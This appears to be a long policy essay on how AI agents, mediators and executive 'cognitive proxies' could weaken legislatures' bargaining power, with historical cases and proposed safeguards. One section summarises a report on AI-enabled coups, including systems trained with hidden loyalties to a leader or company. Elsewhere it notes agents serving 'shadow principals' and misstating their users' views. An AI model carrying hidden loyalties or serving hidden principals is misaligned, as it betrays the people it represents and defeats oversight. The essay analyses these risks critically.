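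The criticism stage is more relevant to legislators. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. To check that this wasn't just because they had put more work into it, the researchers ran another experiment in which participants wrote criticisms, then ranked statements from a version of the machine that had seen the criticisms and from one that hadn't. Statements that took account of the criticisms ranked higher. So asking participants again improved the result, even though the model had already been trained to predict their preferences. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) write that models are unlikely ever to predict preferences perfectly, and that errors could bias the outcome in subtle ways. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

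*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by the scholar Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. For legislators, the practical worry is that a mediator rewarded by its designers for agreement has no reason to tell a small party that it would be better off refusing.

Mediation seems to help most when people are angry. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had people play an online seller arguing with an AI buyer over a refund for a basketball jersey. Either side could walk away, but the seller then lost any bonus. AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than inexperienced human mediators did, and they suggested more trade-offs. The evidence that they also helped both sides find better deals was weaker.

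Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about every issue. This information makes trade-offs easier to find, but it would be dangerous in a legislature. A government office that ran the mediator could use it to work out the worst offer each member would accept, and the minister could then make that offer.

### The case for cheap bargaining

Many agreements that would benefit everyone never happen because finding and enforcing them takes too much work. In the pork-barrel example, two districts gain 10 each from projects that cost the third district 90. The third could offer each of the others 20 to drop the projects. Each of them would end up 10 better off than under the law, and the third would lose 40 instead of 90. If agents could find deals like this in seconds, wasteful laws would be much harder to pass. By Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, legislatures could then also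 require wider majorities, because reaching agreement would take less effort.

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, makes the broadest version of this case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He starts from economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts through private deals if bargaining were cheap and easy. Krier imagines everyone having a personal agent that represents their preferences. A delivery truck's agent might pay the residents of a street for the fumes, or choose another route if they asked too much. In politics, citizens' agents would look for policy compromises with millions of others.

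Others share the economic premise. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that AI agents will dramatically cut the costs of searching, negotiating and transacting. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, imagines agents as "our faithful representatives" that negotiate and verify cheaply.

Krier's strongest argument is about people who each lose too little from a decision to organise. With AI agents, ten thousand residents near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and name a price for its pollution. Legislatures serve such people badly because organised groups start bargaining first. Even if agents only told people that a bill was about to cost them money and whom to write to, legislators would face pressure they now escape.

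Krier also raises problems with the idea, and two matter a great deal for lawmaking. Making bargaining easier doesn't decide who starts with which rights. The third district pays 40 only because the other two have the votes to make it lose 90. Once those two noticed this, they could propose wasteful projects just to collect the payment. Krier accepts that the starting rights are a constitutional choice, which he would leave to existing law and democratic politics.

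The other problem is enforcement. A court can make a trucking company pay, but nobody outside the state can make the state keep its promises. The economist Daron Acemoglu calls this the political Coase theorem problem: people with power can't credibly promise not to exploit it later. Krier hopes that public records and automated auditing will make cheating riskier. They would help where voters, courts or rival politicians can punish a cheat. But being able to read the accounts didn't protect the ally whose coup was worth only 5.

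### Could the agents refuse?

Bargaining restrains a government because it needs the agreement of someone who can refuse and bear the consequences. Whether AI agents could refuse on a legislator's behalf depends partly on who instructs them. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that consumers' agents may also serve "shadow principals", such as the developer or an advertiser. In a legislature, the obvious shadow principal is the party leadership, which might supply agents to all the party's members.

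The leadership could choose a model that suits it instead of giving the agents secret orders. Onami and colleagues also simulated votes in which a legislator's district wanted one thing and the party another. Legislators played by Gemma followed their district's interest 54% of the time, and those played by Qwen did so 6% of the time, so a party whip would prefer Qwen. Lobbyists might prefer it too. About 90% of Qwen's legislators backed a bill after hearing from a group that stood to gain from it, compared with about 30% after hearing from one that stood to lose.

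Agents may also misstate what their users want without anyone intending it. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents interview their users and then join debates without them. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, on a scale where 1 means identical. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough. If legislators' agents also drifted towards one view, they would agree easily because much of the legislators' disagreement would be missing from the talks.

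An agent needs judgment to know when to refuse a deal, and some of the simulated agents seemed to lack it. In Andric's runs without notes, GPT-5.2 with reasoning on made a counter-proposal on every turn until time ran out. An agent that never accepts anything isn't weighing each deal against having no deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which concerns purchasing by firms, lists accepting a deal that is worse than none among the errors to test for. It adds that when an agent has authority to make binding commitments, its errors become contract terms and can recur across many contracts.

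The outcome after a refusal matters just as much. In Andric's scenarios, the authority decided whatever the parties left unresolved, so it got its way in 314 of the 315 runs without notes and never had to win an argument. A minister could offer legislators the same arrangement, letting agents bargain until a deadline and then deciding whatever remained unresolved. This would look generous, but unless the agents were good at reaching agreements, it would work much like a decree.

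Legislators can also refuse more convincingly than agents because refusing can hurt them. A member who brings down a budget may lose her seat, so if she is prepared to do it, her colleagues believe she cares. An agent loses nothing by threatening to walk away, and the other side can reasonably ignore the threat until the member repeats it herself.

If one supplier provides the agents for both sides, that supplier may know both the government's highest offer and the opposition's lowest demand. Van Mulders and colleagues used one base model for all three parties. That is sensible in an experiment but would be a serious weakness in real talks. Both sides' agents could also miss the same flaw in a deal, just as two budget offices using the same model could.

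### Predicting consent and obtaining it

If a good enough simulation predicted that all the coalition partners would accept a compromise, the government might see the talks as a formality and question the need for a vote.

Suppose a simulation is right 90% of the time when it predicts that a party will accept a deal. If it predicts that three parties will accept, and its errors are independent, all three would really accept about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A government that skipped the vote would impose the deal on at least one unwilling party more than a quarter of the time. Without the vote, it might never learn that the prediction was wrong.

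Better models would shrink that error, but even with perfect prediction, the government would choose the worst deal a member would accept. While she still has a vote, she can hold out for more, ask for something on another bill, or change her mind after hearing from her district. Once the prediction replaces her vote, she can do none of these, and the government no longer has to follow the prediction. It could impose 100 instead of 80 and say the model predicted she would agree.

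Members could keep a veto without approving everything. Zhu and colleagues suggest letting delegates act unless their user objects within a set time. That would save legislators much effort on minor matters, and many British statutory instruments already work this way. But people don't often check what others do in their name. Only eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted opinions through Habermolt's own system ever changed one, although the site emailed users weekly to ask them to review their agents' actions.

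## Could weaker legislatures lead to a lasting concentration of power?

A legislator's vote protects her only as long as the government needs something from her or the people she represents. In early parliaments that was usually money. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how this worked in seventeenth-century England. Custom required the king to run the government mostly on his own income from Crown lands, customs duties and feudal dues. Parliament had little say over how he spent it, and influenced policy mainly by granting or refusing the extra taxes he needed for wars.

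In 1617 James I spent £486,000 and took in £450,000. He filled such gaps by selling Crown land, which reduced his income in every later year. His son Charles I sold the rest and collected customs duties without Parliament's consent. Higher duties in the 1630s almost freed him from needing Parliament, and he didn't call one from 1629 until 1640, when a war with Scotland left him so short of money that he had to.

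After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements, including its debts. The Crown benefited too, because lenders now trusted it, and government borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years. Religious conflict also drove much of this history, as North and Weingast acknowledge, so money explains only part of Parliament's rise.

Rulers often broke their promises when they found a better source of funds. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun operating on a larger scale. People do best when the ruler can't easily replace or trap them. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argue that governments may adopt the policies taxpayers want to make them more willing to pay, and that taxpayers get better terms the more easily they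 can move their assets. A king therefore has more reason to listen to a merchant, who can send his ships to another port, than to a farmer, who can't move his field.

### States that live on oil

Oil revenue lets a government fund itself without taxing many people, so oil states are the nearest thing to a test of what happens when governments no longer need to. Rose Hadshar, who works at the research organisation Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that oil supplies roughly 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Equatorial Guinea's ruling family treats the state's income as its own. Of these countries, only Norway is a healthy democracy.

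Norway may have escaped the resource curse because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, or because it never depended on oil as heavily as other oil states did. If its institutions protected it, established democracies are probably fairly safe from a similar effect of AI. If its lower dependence on oil did, they may not be, because Hadshar expects nearly all government revenue to come from AI eventually.

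Statistical studies have also reached conflicting results. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that countries relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that countries hadn't become more authoritarian as their own oil income rose. In 2014 Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered that oil started to hold back democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over profits that foreign companies used to keep. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether AI profits go to the government or stay with private companies.

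Kuwait had the most assertive parliament of the Gulf monarchies until May 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Oil pays for most of Kuwait's budget, so the government's income didn't depend on voters' goodwill.

### If the state needs fewer people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning from money to everything else a state gets from its people. Governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because states need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. Even a dictator needs guards, which limits how badly he can treat the groups they come from. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could do much of this work, and that governments will want it to because rival states will be using AI in the same way.

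Suppose a government spends 100 a year and raises 80 of it by taxing wages. A month-long general strike costs it about 7 in lost revenue. If AI companies later pay 90 and wages supply only 10, the same strike costs it less than 1. The strikers can still vote, but they have lost most of their power to pressure the government between elections.

If tax revenue shifted from wages to AI companies, the legislature in a constitutional democracy would keep its legal powers over money, because a tax on AI companies needs a law just as a tax on wages does. But Parliament's refusals to grant money worked against the Stuarts because wealthy people backed them and had money that the king lacked. A legislature whose voters contribute little tax would have less to fall back on if the executive ignored it. A few AI companies would have more leverage. By Bates and Lien's reasoning, they would get especially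 good terms if they could move their business abroad, which is easier for a model than for a data centre.

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, objected that retired and unemployed people in rich democracies can already vote, and that these countries broadly look after their interests. This is a good objection, since pensioners are often among the voters politicians least want to offend. Hadshar replied that most of the world's people don't live in democracies, and that beliefs about who deserves a say could change quickly once AI produces much of what people read. Pensioners also live among a working majority who expect to retire one day, so how they are treated is poor evidence about a society where hardly anyone works.

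This part of the argument is about the future. Workers' share of US national income has stayed close to 60% for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and a government that raises its money from wages still needs the cooperation of the people it taxes, as Charles I did.

### The president's preferences in every office

A government could gain from AI much sooner by using it to control its existing officials more closely. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) develops this idea for the United States. Its title refers to the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that the president should control everything the executive branch does. The Supreme Court has been moving towards that theory. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission and other independent agencies without cause (Point of Order,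 *The Unitary Executive (Part I)*, 2026).

But a president who can fire the head of an agency still can't supervise nearly three million employees. Harry Truman predicted in 1952 that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen." Rozenshtein thinks this practical difficulty has limited presidents more than the constitution has, and that AI could remove it.

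Developers would train what Rozenshtein calls a "cognitive proxy" on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would have to check their memos and decisions with it. Even a hard-working president can follow perhaps 30 issues, but the model would assess every wetlands permit and organic food label. Staff would regularly show the president a sample of its decisions and correct the model where he disagreed.

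In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an Executive Functions conversation, Rozenshtein gives asylum as an example. An agency could have a model score every application, and the White House could set the pass mark. If 40% of applicants pass with a mark of 50 out of 100, raising it to 70 might cut that to 10% overnight, in every office. The statute Congress negotiated would be unchanged, but it would have much less influence over who gets asylum.

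Jack Goldsmith, the law professor who interviewed Rozenshtein, doubted that a model could learn the wishes of a president who keeps changing them. After US forces struck a boat off Venezuela for a second time, Donald Trump said he wouldn't have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have ordered it himself if it brought no bad publicity. Goldsmith also doubted that the government was competent enough to build such a system within three to five years. Only about half of the AI uses in the federal inventory of April 2026 were in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Rozenshtein accepts that government will move slowly, but says even a 10% more powerful president would be a big change.

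Goldsmith asked why any of this is bad, since voters elect the president but not the officials. Rozenshtein answered that it depends on what you think democracy is, and asked people to imagine a president they dislike with the same powers. A legislature can also object that a statute is a bargain among several parties who could each have blocked it. A model trained on the current president's wishes represents at most one of those parties, and none if the law passed under an earlier president.

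The same technology could in principle advance a statute's aims instead. Caputo argues that if an AI system reliably pursued those aims, overseers could worry less about procedure and look at whether it was achieving them. Such a system might carry out Congress's bargain more faithfully than human officials do, but the people who buy and configure these systems mostly answer to the president.

Jason DiNapoli, an army lawyer, thinks presidents would gain more from using AI to send information up to them. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), he imagines one model in the Oval Office, with separate agents reading each department's data. Most current rules on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which don't legally bind the president, so few would restrict such a model. A president who had one could learn in a minute what a congressional committee might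 wait months to get from an agency.

### Why unity might matter

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Christoph Winter hypothesise that AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts unless someone acts to prevent it. The executive has one head, while Congress has 535 voting members who mostly act as members of their parties. The executive also does more things, so it has more uses for AI. And data centres and models are easier to control centrally than the skills of millions of people.

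Congress could lose power to executive agencies even if, as Sanders and Schneier predict, AI helps it write detailed laws. For example, if AI made congressional staff twice as productive and agency staff four times as productive, Congress would write better laws but fall further behind the agencies.

Executives aren't very unified either, which is the weak point of the hypothesis. Russian ministries fought each other through amendments in the Duma, and staff at the US Transportation Department told reporters about a plan they disliked. Unity would have to come partly from systems like Rozenshtein's proxy, which don't exist yet on the scale he describes. If they never work well, the executive's advantage will mostly be its greater size and better information, which it had before AI.

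### Delay, refusal and disclosure

Human officials restrain a president by delaying, refusing and telling other people. Rozenshtein lists the quieter methods, such as carrying out an order slowly or deliberately misunderstanding it. Delay gives legislators and judges time to act before a policy takes effect, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that AI could carry out a policy before a court could stop it.

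Refusal can work even when the official has no legal protection from being fired. Richard Nixon's White House wanted the tax authorities to audit people on a list of his enemies. The Treasury secretary and the tax commissioner refused, although Nixon could have fired either of them. Point of Order attributes their refusal to their belief that they had their own duty to carry out the law faithfully, and to the tax agency's tradition of independence.

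Refusal to follow orders has also protected a legislature directly. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The 190 members who got inside voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it a few hours later. The special forces commander testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag members out and that he had not obeyed. The Assembly had a constitutional right to hold that vote, but its ability to do so also depended on soldiers who were reluctant to use force.

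Legislatures usually find out that something is wrong when an insider discloses it. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, all of which insiders revealed. Agencies will build their AI systems to keep secrets, so officials may give those systems the work they most want to hide.

A scheme is much less likely to be exposed if it needs fewer people. If it needs 100 officials and each independently has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. If AI cuts the team to ten, the chance falls to about 18%, and with three people it is about 6%.

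Officials watch each other, though, and when most go along, the rest usually do too. Many German civil servants who had worked for the Weimar Republic kept working under Hitler. Officials also obstruct lawful policies that voters chose. Human resistance is therefore an unreliable and sometimes undemocratic check, but some of the worst abuses require many people to cooperate, and AI may reduce that number to a few.

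### Coups and slower routes

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers the extreme case. It describes three ways a few people could use AI to seize a state without persuading an army to join them. A head of state might have military and government AI made loyal to him personally, a company's leaders might give its systems hidden loyalties that later models inherit, or a small group might have sole access to AI far ahead of everyone else's.

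Legislatures can do the most about a coup like this before it starts, because they fund the armed forces and can set conditions on what the forces buy, as long as members know what to ask. Once a coup begins, a vote like the one in Seoul works only if the people with the weapons obey it. Hidden loyalties are an even worse problem for a legislature, because if tests don't detect the loyalties, members might approve the system that later overthrows the legislature.

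Davidson puts more weight on such power grabs than Hadshar, who thinks wealth and confusion matter more than he expects. In the future she sketched for 80,000 Hours, no one seizes power by force. Parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. The candidates compete over who will hand out the most money, and people are content because they're getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides on foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people believe. A legislature in this world would have real elections but would simply approve the group's decisions.

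Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes another way power could become concentrated, by influencing legislators themselves. AI could run an intense, personal campaign to win over each member of Congress, with offers of money and expert help with re-election. Lobbyists already do this for a few important members. With AI, they could do it for all 535 and be far better at guessing what each one wants.

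Hadshar describes several of these routes as speculative. She adds that they would harm nearly everyone, including most people who are powerful now, so anyone who could see what was happening would strongly oppose them. But large projects have always needed many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 at its peak. A leader who needs only a few dozen people can attempt things that most people would refuse to help with.

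### Legislatures that gave power away

Legislatures have surrendered their powers many times without AI. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo calls it "executive aggrandizement" when elected leaders weaken the checks on their power step by step, often by lawful means. Davidson drew parallels with Venezuela and Hungary in an interview with the Future of Life Institute. Those cases and Germany in 1933 suggest that slow drafting was never much of an obstacle to legislatures losing power.

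| | Germany, 1933 | Venezuela, 2010 | Hungary, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Economic distress and an alleged communist threat | Floods | Covid-19 |
| Who supplied the votes | Nazis, nationalists, the Catholic Centre Party and smaller parties | An outgoing assembly loyal to President Chávez | Prime Minister Orbán's two-thirds majority |
| Time limit | Four years | 18 months | None |
| What followed | Renewals until the regime fell in 1945 | New powers for Chávez's successor in 2013 | An end after 11 weeks, then other emergency powers |

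Germany's Enabling Act had five short articles, which a competent lawyer could have written in a morning. It let Hitler's cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, the German parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The Reichstag had already lost much of its role. In 1932 it was so divided that it passed only five laws, while the president issued about 60 emergency decrees.

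Hitler needed two-thirds of the votes to pass the Enabling Act in 1933, and the Nazis and their nationalist allies held 340 of the 647 seats. Police had arrested the Communist members or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers surrounded the building. The Centre Party voted yes after Hitler promised to respect the rights of the churches and some limits on his powers. Only the Social Democrats voted against, and the Act passed by 444 votes to 94. By voting yes, the Centre Party gave up the power it would have needed to hold Hitler to his promises. English politicians solved this problem after 1688 by making the Crown come back to Parliament for any change.

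Venezuela's constitution lets the National Assembly authorise the president to issue decrees with the force of law, if three-fifths of members agree. Chávez received such powers four times. In the 2010 election his party kept its majority but fell just short of three-fifths, so the old assembly granted him 18 months of decree powers before the new members took office. In 2013 his successor, Nicolás Maduro, was one vote short of the three-fifths he needed for decree powers. The assembly stripped an opposition-aligned member of her immunity, and her substitute voted for the law.

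In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in 2010 with just over half the vote. It drafted a new constitution, which one of the main drafters said he wrote on his iPad. Parliament passed it about five weeks after receiving the text, almost entirely with the government's own votes. A 2020 pandemic law let the government suspend Acts of Parliament by decree. In 2022 parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could justify similar powers.

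Legislators in Venezuela and Hungary handed power to their leader mainly out of party loyalty. They had won their seats through the leader and expected to keep them the same way. Tsebelis would count a disciplined majority of this kind as a single veto player. In Germany the government also used violence. All three governments used an emergency, which gave hesitant members a reason to say yes and made opponents look irresponsible. If these cases are a good guide, a legislature with loyal majorities and weak courts is at risk of losing its power whether or not its government uses AI. But all three cases ended badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often legislatures grant emergency powers and later get them back, as many did after Covid-19.

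### What AI would add

AI could let an executive do much more with decree powers granted by a legislature, especially if those powers expire. Chávez issued 49 decree-laws in November 2001, just before one grant ran out, and 26 more when another ended in July 2008. His ministries had to write them all, but a government with capable models could replace most of a country's legal code in the same period. The new laws would stay in force after its powers expired, and the legislature would need a majority to reverse each one.

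AI may also lead to more emergencies. Rozenshtein points out that the United States already has more than 40 national emergencies in force. He expects AI-driven attacks on power grids and banks could create a permanent threat. Courts usually defer to presidents in an emergency. The president's own AI might assess whether the threat was real, and legislators who doubted the threat would need evidence held by the executive.

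Carrying out the decrees would take fewer people. Two weeks after the Enabling Act, Hitler's government issued a law to dismiss Jewish officials and political opponents from the civil service, which suggests it thought officials' loyalty mattered. A future government might replace reluctant officials with software instead of finding loyal, capable recruits.

A leader might inherit AI software from an earlier government. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, considers governments that adopt AI responsibly, with clear rules about what it may do and records that reviewers can check. Clear rules are also easier for a later leader's staff to learn. They can test the system until they know which decisions will pass review, then keep their decisions barely within the rules. The officials who wrote the rules may have left by then, and the reviewers would see only decisions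 that comply.

### Getting power back

Legislatures have recovered lost powers when rulers needed them again, when voters changed the government or when a regime fell. Charles I had ruled without Parliament for 11 years when the Scottish war forced him to ask it for taxes. The Parliament that met in November 1640 quickly made him accept a law requiring a Parliament to meet at least every three years. A government with ample income from AI might never have to ask its legislature for taxes.

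Elections can reverse a concentration of power if the opposition can still win them. Poland's Law and Justice party lost its majority in 2023 after eight years in government, during which it took control of much of the court system. The new government struggled to undo the changes because the president, an ally of Law and Justice, could veto its bills. Officials who can block laws make it harder for a leader to gather power, but they also make it harder for a later government to undo what that leader did.

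Hadshar argues that AI would weaken the remaining ways to end a concentration of power. Strikes achieve little if machines do the work, and an uprising is unlikely to beat an automated army. Dictators' deaths have often given legislatures and rivals an opening, as Sékou Touré's did for soldiers in Guinea, but a government run by AI trained on a leader's wishes could keep following them after he dies.

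That last possibility requires AI that a regime can trust completely. Hadshar notes that leaders may hesitate to rely on systems that might turn on them. Even a model that faithfully copied a dead leader would need someone to decide when its answers were out of date. That person would inherit much of the leader's power, so rivals would have a reason to fight over the job.

A ruler with an automated state would also need chips, electricity and engineers, possibly from a handful of companies or from abroad. Those suppliers could withhold what he needed, as English taxpayers once could, so he would have to bargain with them. But a chip supplier could settle for a contract that was good for itself, whereas Parliament's bargains in the 1640s and after 1688 also gave some protection to people who took no part in them, because its members represented many of the country's property owners and wanted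 rules that applied to all owners.

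## Which safeguards would preserve bargaining as a check?

After 1688 the English Crown had to return to Parliament whenever it wanted to change its agreements, so members could ask for something each time. Most rules that parliaments have proposed for AI don't give members this kind of opportunity. They cover who writes a text, who checks it and who discloses using a chatbot. Such rules can help members understand what they are voting on, but to bargain, members also need time, information and a legal right to say no.

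### Personal responsibility

On 4 November 2026 Roberta Metsola told members of the European Parliament (MEPs) that drafting an amendment with AI "cannot replace fundamentally the constructive debate with a colleague" (Griera, 2026, *Metsola tells MEPs not to rely on AI when drafting laws*). She thinks members are responsible for every decision, whatever tool they used. This accountability rule addresses the power that drafters and system operators gain when members approve text without checking it. It would work by creating more serious consequences for members who approve text carelessly.

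If voters blamed members personally for flawed laws, members would keep checking drafts only if the blame grew as models improved. In the earlier example, checking a draft took a member 5 units of effort, a flaw did her 30 units of harm, and she stopped checking once only one draft in ten was flawed. If personal blame raised the harm from a flaw to 60, not checking would do her 6 units of harm on average, and she would start again. But if a better model then halved the error rate, the average harm would fall to 3 and she would stop. Blame probably won't keep growing, because hundreds of colleagues will have voted for the same text.

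Members also need lawyers to help them check texts, since making them responsible for a text does little good otherwise. *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alessandro Chiocchetti, the European Parliament's secretary-general, described an MEP who got wrong legal advice from an AI tool. The Parliament's lawyers took two days to prove it wrong.

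On 12 November MEPs adopted a resolution against letting AI replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions. The vote was 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Haberler's *Avrupa Parlamentosu yapay zekada insan denetimi çağrısını 405 oyla kabul etti* (2026) notes that the resolution isn't binding.

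### Disclosure

The European Parliament's staff have had to label AI-assisted work since 2024, but MEPs don't have to say when AI helped with an amendment, a question or a speech. The Parliament's administration is preparing guidelines that ask everyone to be open about using AI, keep sensitive files out of public tools and check the results. A binding rule for MEPs may require a change to the Parliament's rules of procedure, which MEPs themselves would have to approve.

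Disclosing AI use could restore information that members use in bargaining. Colleagues who know that an amendment took a minute to draft won't mistake it for a sign of strong feeling. Lawyers would also know which clauses to ask about. But disclosure puts honest members at a disadvantage, because admitting to AI use can defeat a bill, as Ramiro Rosário expected in Porto Alegre. Undisclosed AI text already reaches parliaments, and it is hard to prove whether AI wrote a given paragraph.

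A general label will also stop being informative once nearly everyone uses AI. It would be more useful for members to list the provisions the AI added without being asked. In Porto Alegre that list would have contained the 30-day deadline and the negligence exception, and the councillors could have argued about who should pay.

### Banning machine decisions

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 to stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. A law would be void if AI had replaced human judgment in making it. Members could still use AI to draft, research, compare and summarise laws, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). The amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both houses and then the voters' approval.

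Krell didn't explain who would decide that AI had replaced human judgment, or how. Ryan Calo told NPR that such a law needs to be precise about what it forbids and to whom. The Porto Alegre ordinance shows how hard that is. People chose its subject, voted for it and signed it, but nobody had thought up the negligence exception. If Krell's test covers only the final vote, almost no law will fail it. If it covers individual clauses, a single clause could invalidate a long statute, and anyone who lost the vote could sue and demand members' chat histories. Judges would then gain some of the power that the amendment was meant to keep with legislators.

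The amendment would also go into the part of California's constitution that deals with the legislature, so it may leave the governor's agencies free to write regulations however they like. A ban that binds only legislators would increase the executive's advantage.

The worries behind a ban are reasonable. Calo fears that legislators who depend on AI will never learn to write laws, and Cary Coglianese fears that they will stop thinking problems through. Public disapproval may limit politicians' reliance on AI even without a ban. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, faced a backlash in October 2026 after he cited Google's Gemini to support letting the heads of investigative agencies attend cabinet meetings.

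### Knowledge and judgment

Mauro Zamboni draws a similar line, allowing AI to do knowledge work but not to exercise legislative judgment. Another reason he gives, in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, is that legislation shapes the future, while AI's knowledge depends on the past. He would also let AI's role depend on whether a law is being adopted, carried out or evaluated.

Under this framework, an AI system could calculate what the flood barrier gains or loses at each discount rate, and members would then choose the rate. The framework fails if an official has already picked 7% and members see only the resulting loss, because that figure looks like a fact but depends on the official's judgment. Someone independent has to notice when a figure contains such a judgment.

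Italy's parliament comes close to Zamboni's division. Its internal rules and many AI tools aim to support members' decisions without replacing them, according to Policy Circle's *Can artificial intelligence strengthen democracy?*. In *Avenues et défis de l'IA dans la procédure législative*, Citino (2026) considers a later stage, in which AI agents draft major parts of statutes, and recommends caution and a legal framework.

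Bresciani (2025) is more relaxed and regards AI in parliaments as constitutionally neutral, provided that its contributions remain open to public debate. He points out that human experts can be opaque and biased too, and that AI could open technical debates to more people. His condition is easier to apply than Zamboni's, because checking whether members can challenge a figure is simpler than deciding whether it counts as knowledge. But members can't challenge a forecast if the ministry withholds the data.

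### Analysts and models the legislature controls

A legislature with its own models and analysts depends less on the executive's figures. The European Parliament is building the EPGenAI Hub, a platform intended for sensitive work that runs on the Parliament's own systems. Collins (2026), in *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’*, reports that it will offer models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral. Having several suppliers makes it less likely that everyone misses the same flaw, and leaves alternatives if one supplier withdraws.

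Tools alone won't be enough, and De Vrieze argues in *AI integration in lawmaking requires a parliamentary change process* that parliaments also have to change how they handle data and how their staff work. Guidelines from the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD, 2024) include training and capacity building alongside ethics and privacy. But MEPs have asked for an AI observatory to support their committees on the condition that it is budget-neutral (*MEPs propose an Observatory for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so its staff would presumably have to come from other work.

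Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests that the US Congress revive its Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body it closed in 1995. It also proposes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, be able to audit AI in national security.

Opposition members usually have the most reason to question a forecast, but they also have the most trouble getting the data behind it. If the majority's leaders ran the legislature's AI platform, opposition members might also fear that someone was reading their drafts. They would need private accounts and a right to information that the majority couldn't block. Under Germany's constitution, a quarter of the members of the lower house can force a parliamentary inquiry. A similar right could let the opposition make a ministry hand over its data and rerun its forecast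 with the opposition's assumptions. This right would be much weaker in a country where the ruling party holds nearly all the seats.

### Time to read and object

Minimum review periods protect members from having to vote on a text they have only just seen. Several legislatures already have them.

| Where | Minimum period | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| US House of Representatives | 72 hours before a vote | The majority can waive it |
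| New York | Three legislative days before a vote | The governor certifies that an immediate vote is necessary |
| California | 72 hours before a vote | The governor declares an emergency and two-thirds of the house agree |
| EU national parliaments | Eight weeks before ministers take up a proposal | An exception for urgent cases |

AI makes mandatory waiting periods before a vote more valuable, because a model can read the bill while members use the time to bargain. A member still has to call the hospital in her district, find allies and agree on an amendment. Seventy-two hours is very little time for that, even if she no longer has to spend any of it reading. The waiting period should start only when members have both the final text and the data behind the forecast of its effects.

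These rules are weakest in their exceptions. New York's governor can lift a rule that protects legislators from the governor, and US House leaders can usually arrange a quick vote when they want one. California's rule is harder to avoid because an exception requires agreement from both branches and a large majority.

### Changing what happens without agreement

Requiring legislative approval for major delegated rules would limit the executive's ability to make law while the legislature does nothing. The US House has passed several versions of the REINS Act, which would require both chambers to approve most rules costing the economy at least $100 million a year before they take effect, but the Senate did not pass them. Florida has had a similar requirement since 2010 for rules that cost more than $1 million over five years.

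This safeguard protects existing rules better than it shapes new ones. In the earlier pollutant example, the House wants a strictness of 60, the Senate 50 and the president 30, and the law was meant to produce 45. If there is no limit yet and the agency proposes 30, both chambers will approve it because they prefer 30 to no limit. If the limit is already 45 and the agency wants to relax it to 30, both will refuse. AI will probably speed up repeal more than new regulation, so a requirement that left out repeals would not cover the cases where it works best.

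An agency could avoid the vote by splitting a $150 million rule into two smaller ones, which takes little effort with AI. Leaders could also put a hundred rules into one bill and ask members to accept or reject them all. The vote could also undermine the original bargain, because a chamber that dislikes an old statute could refuse every rule made under it without having the votes to repeal it.

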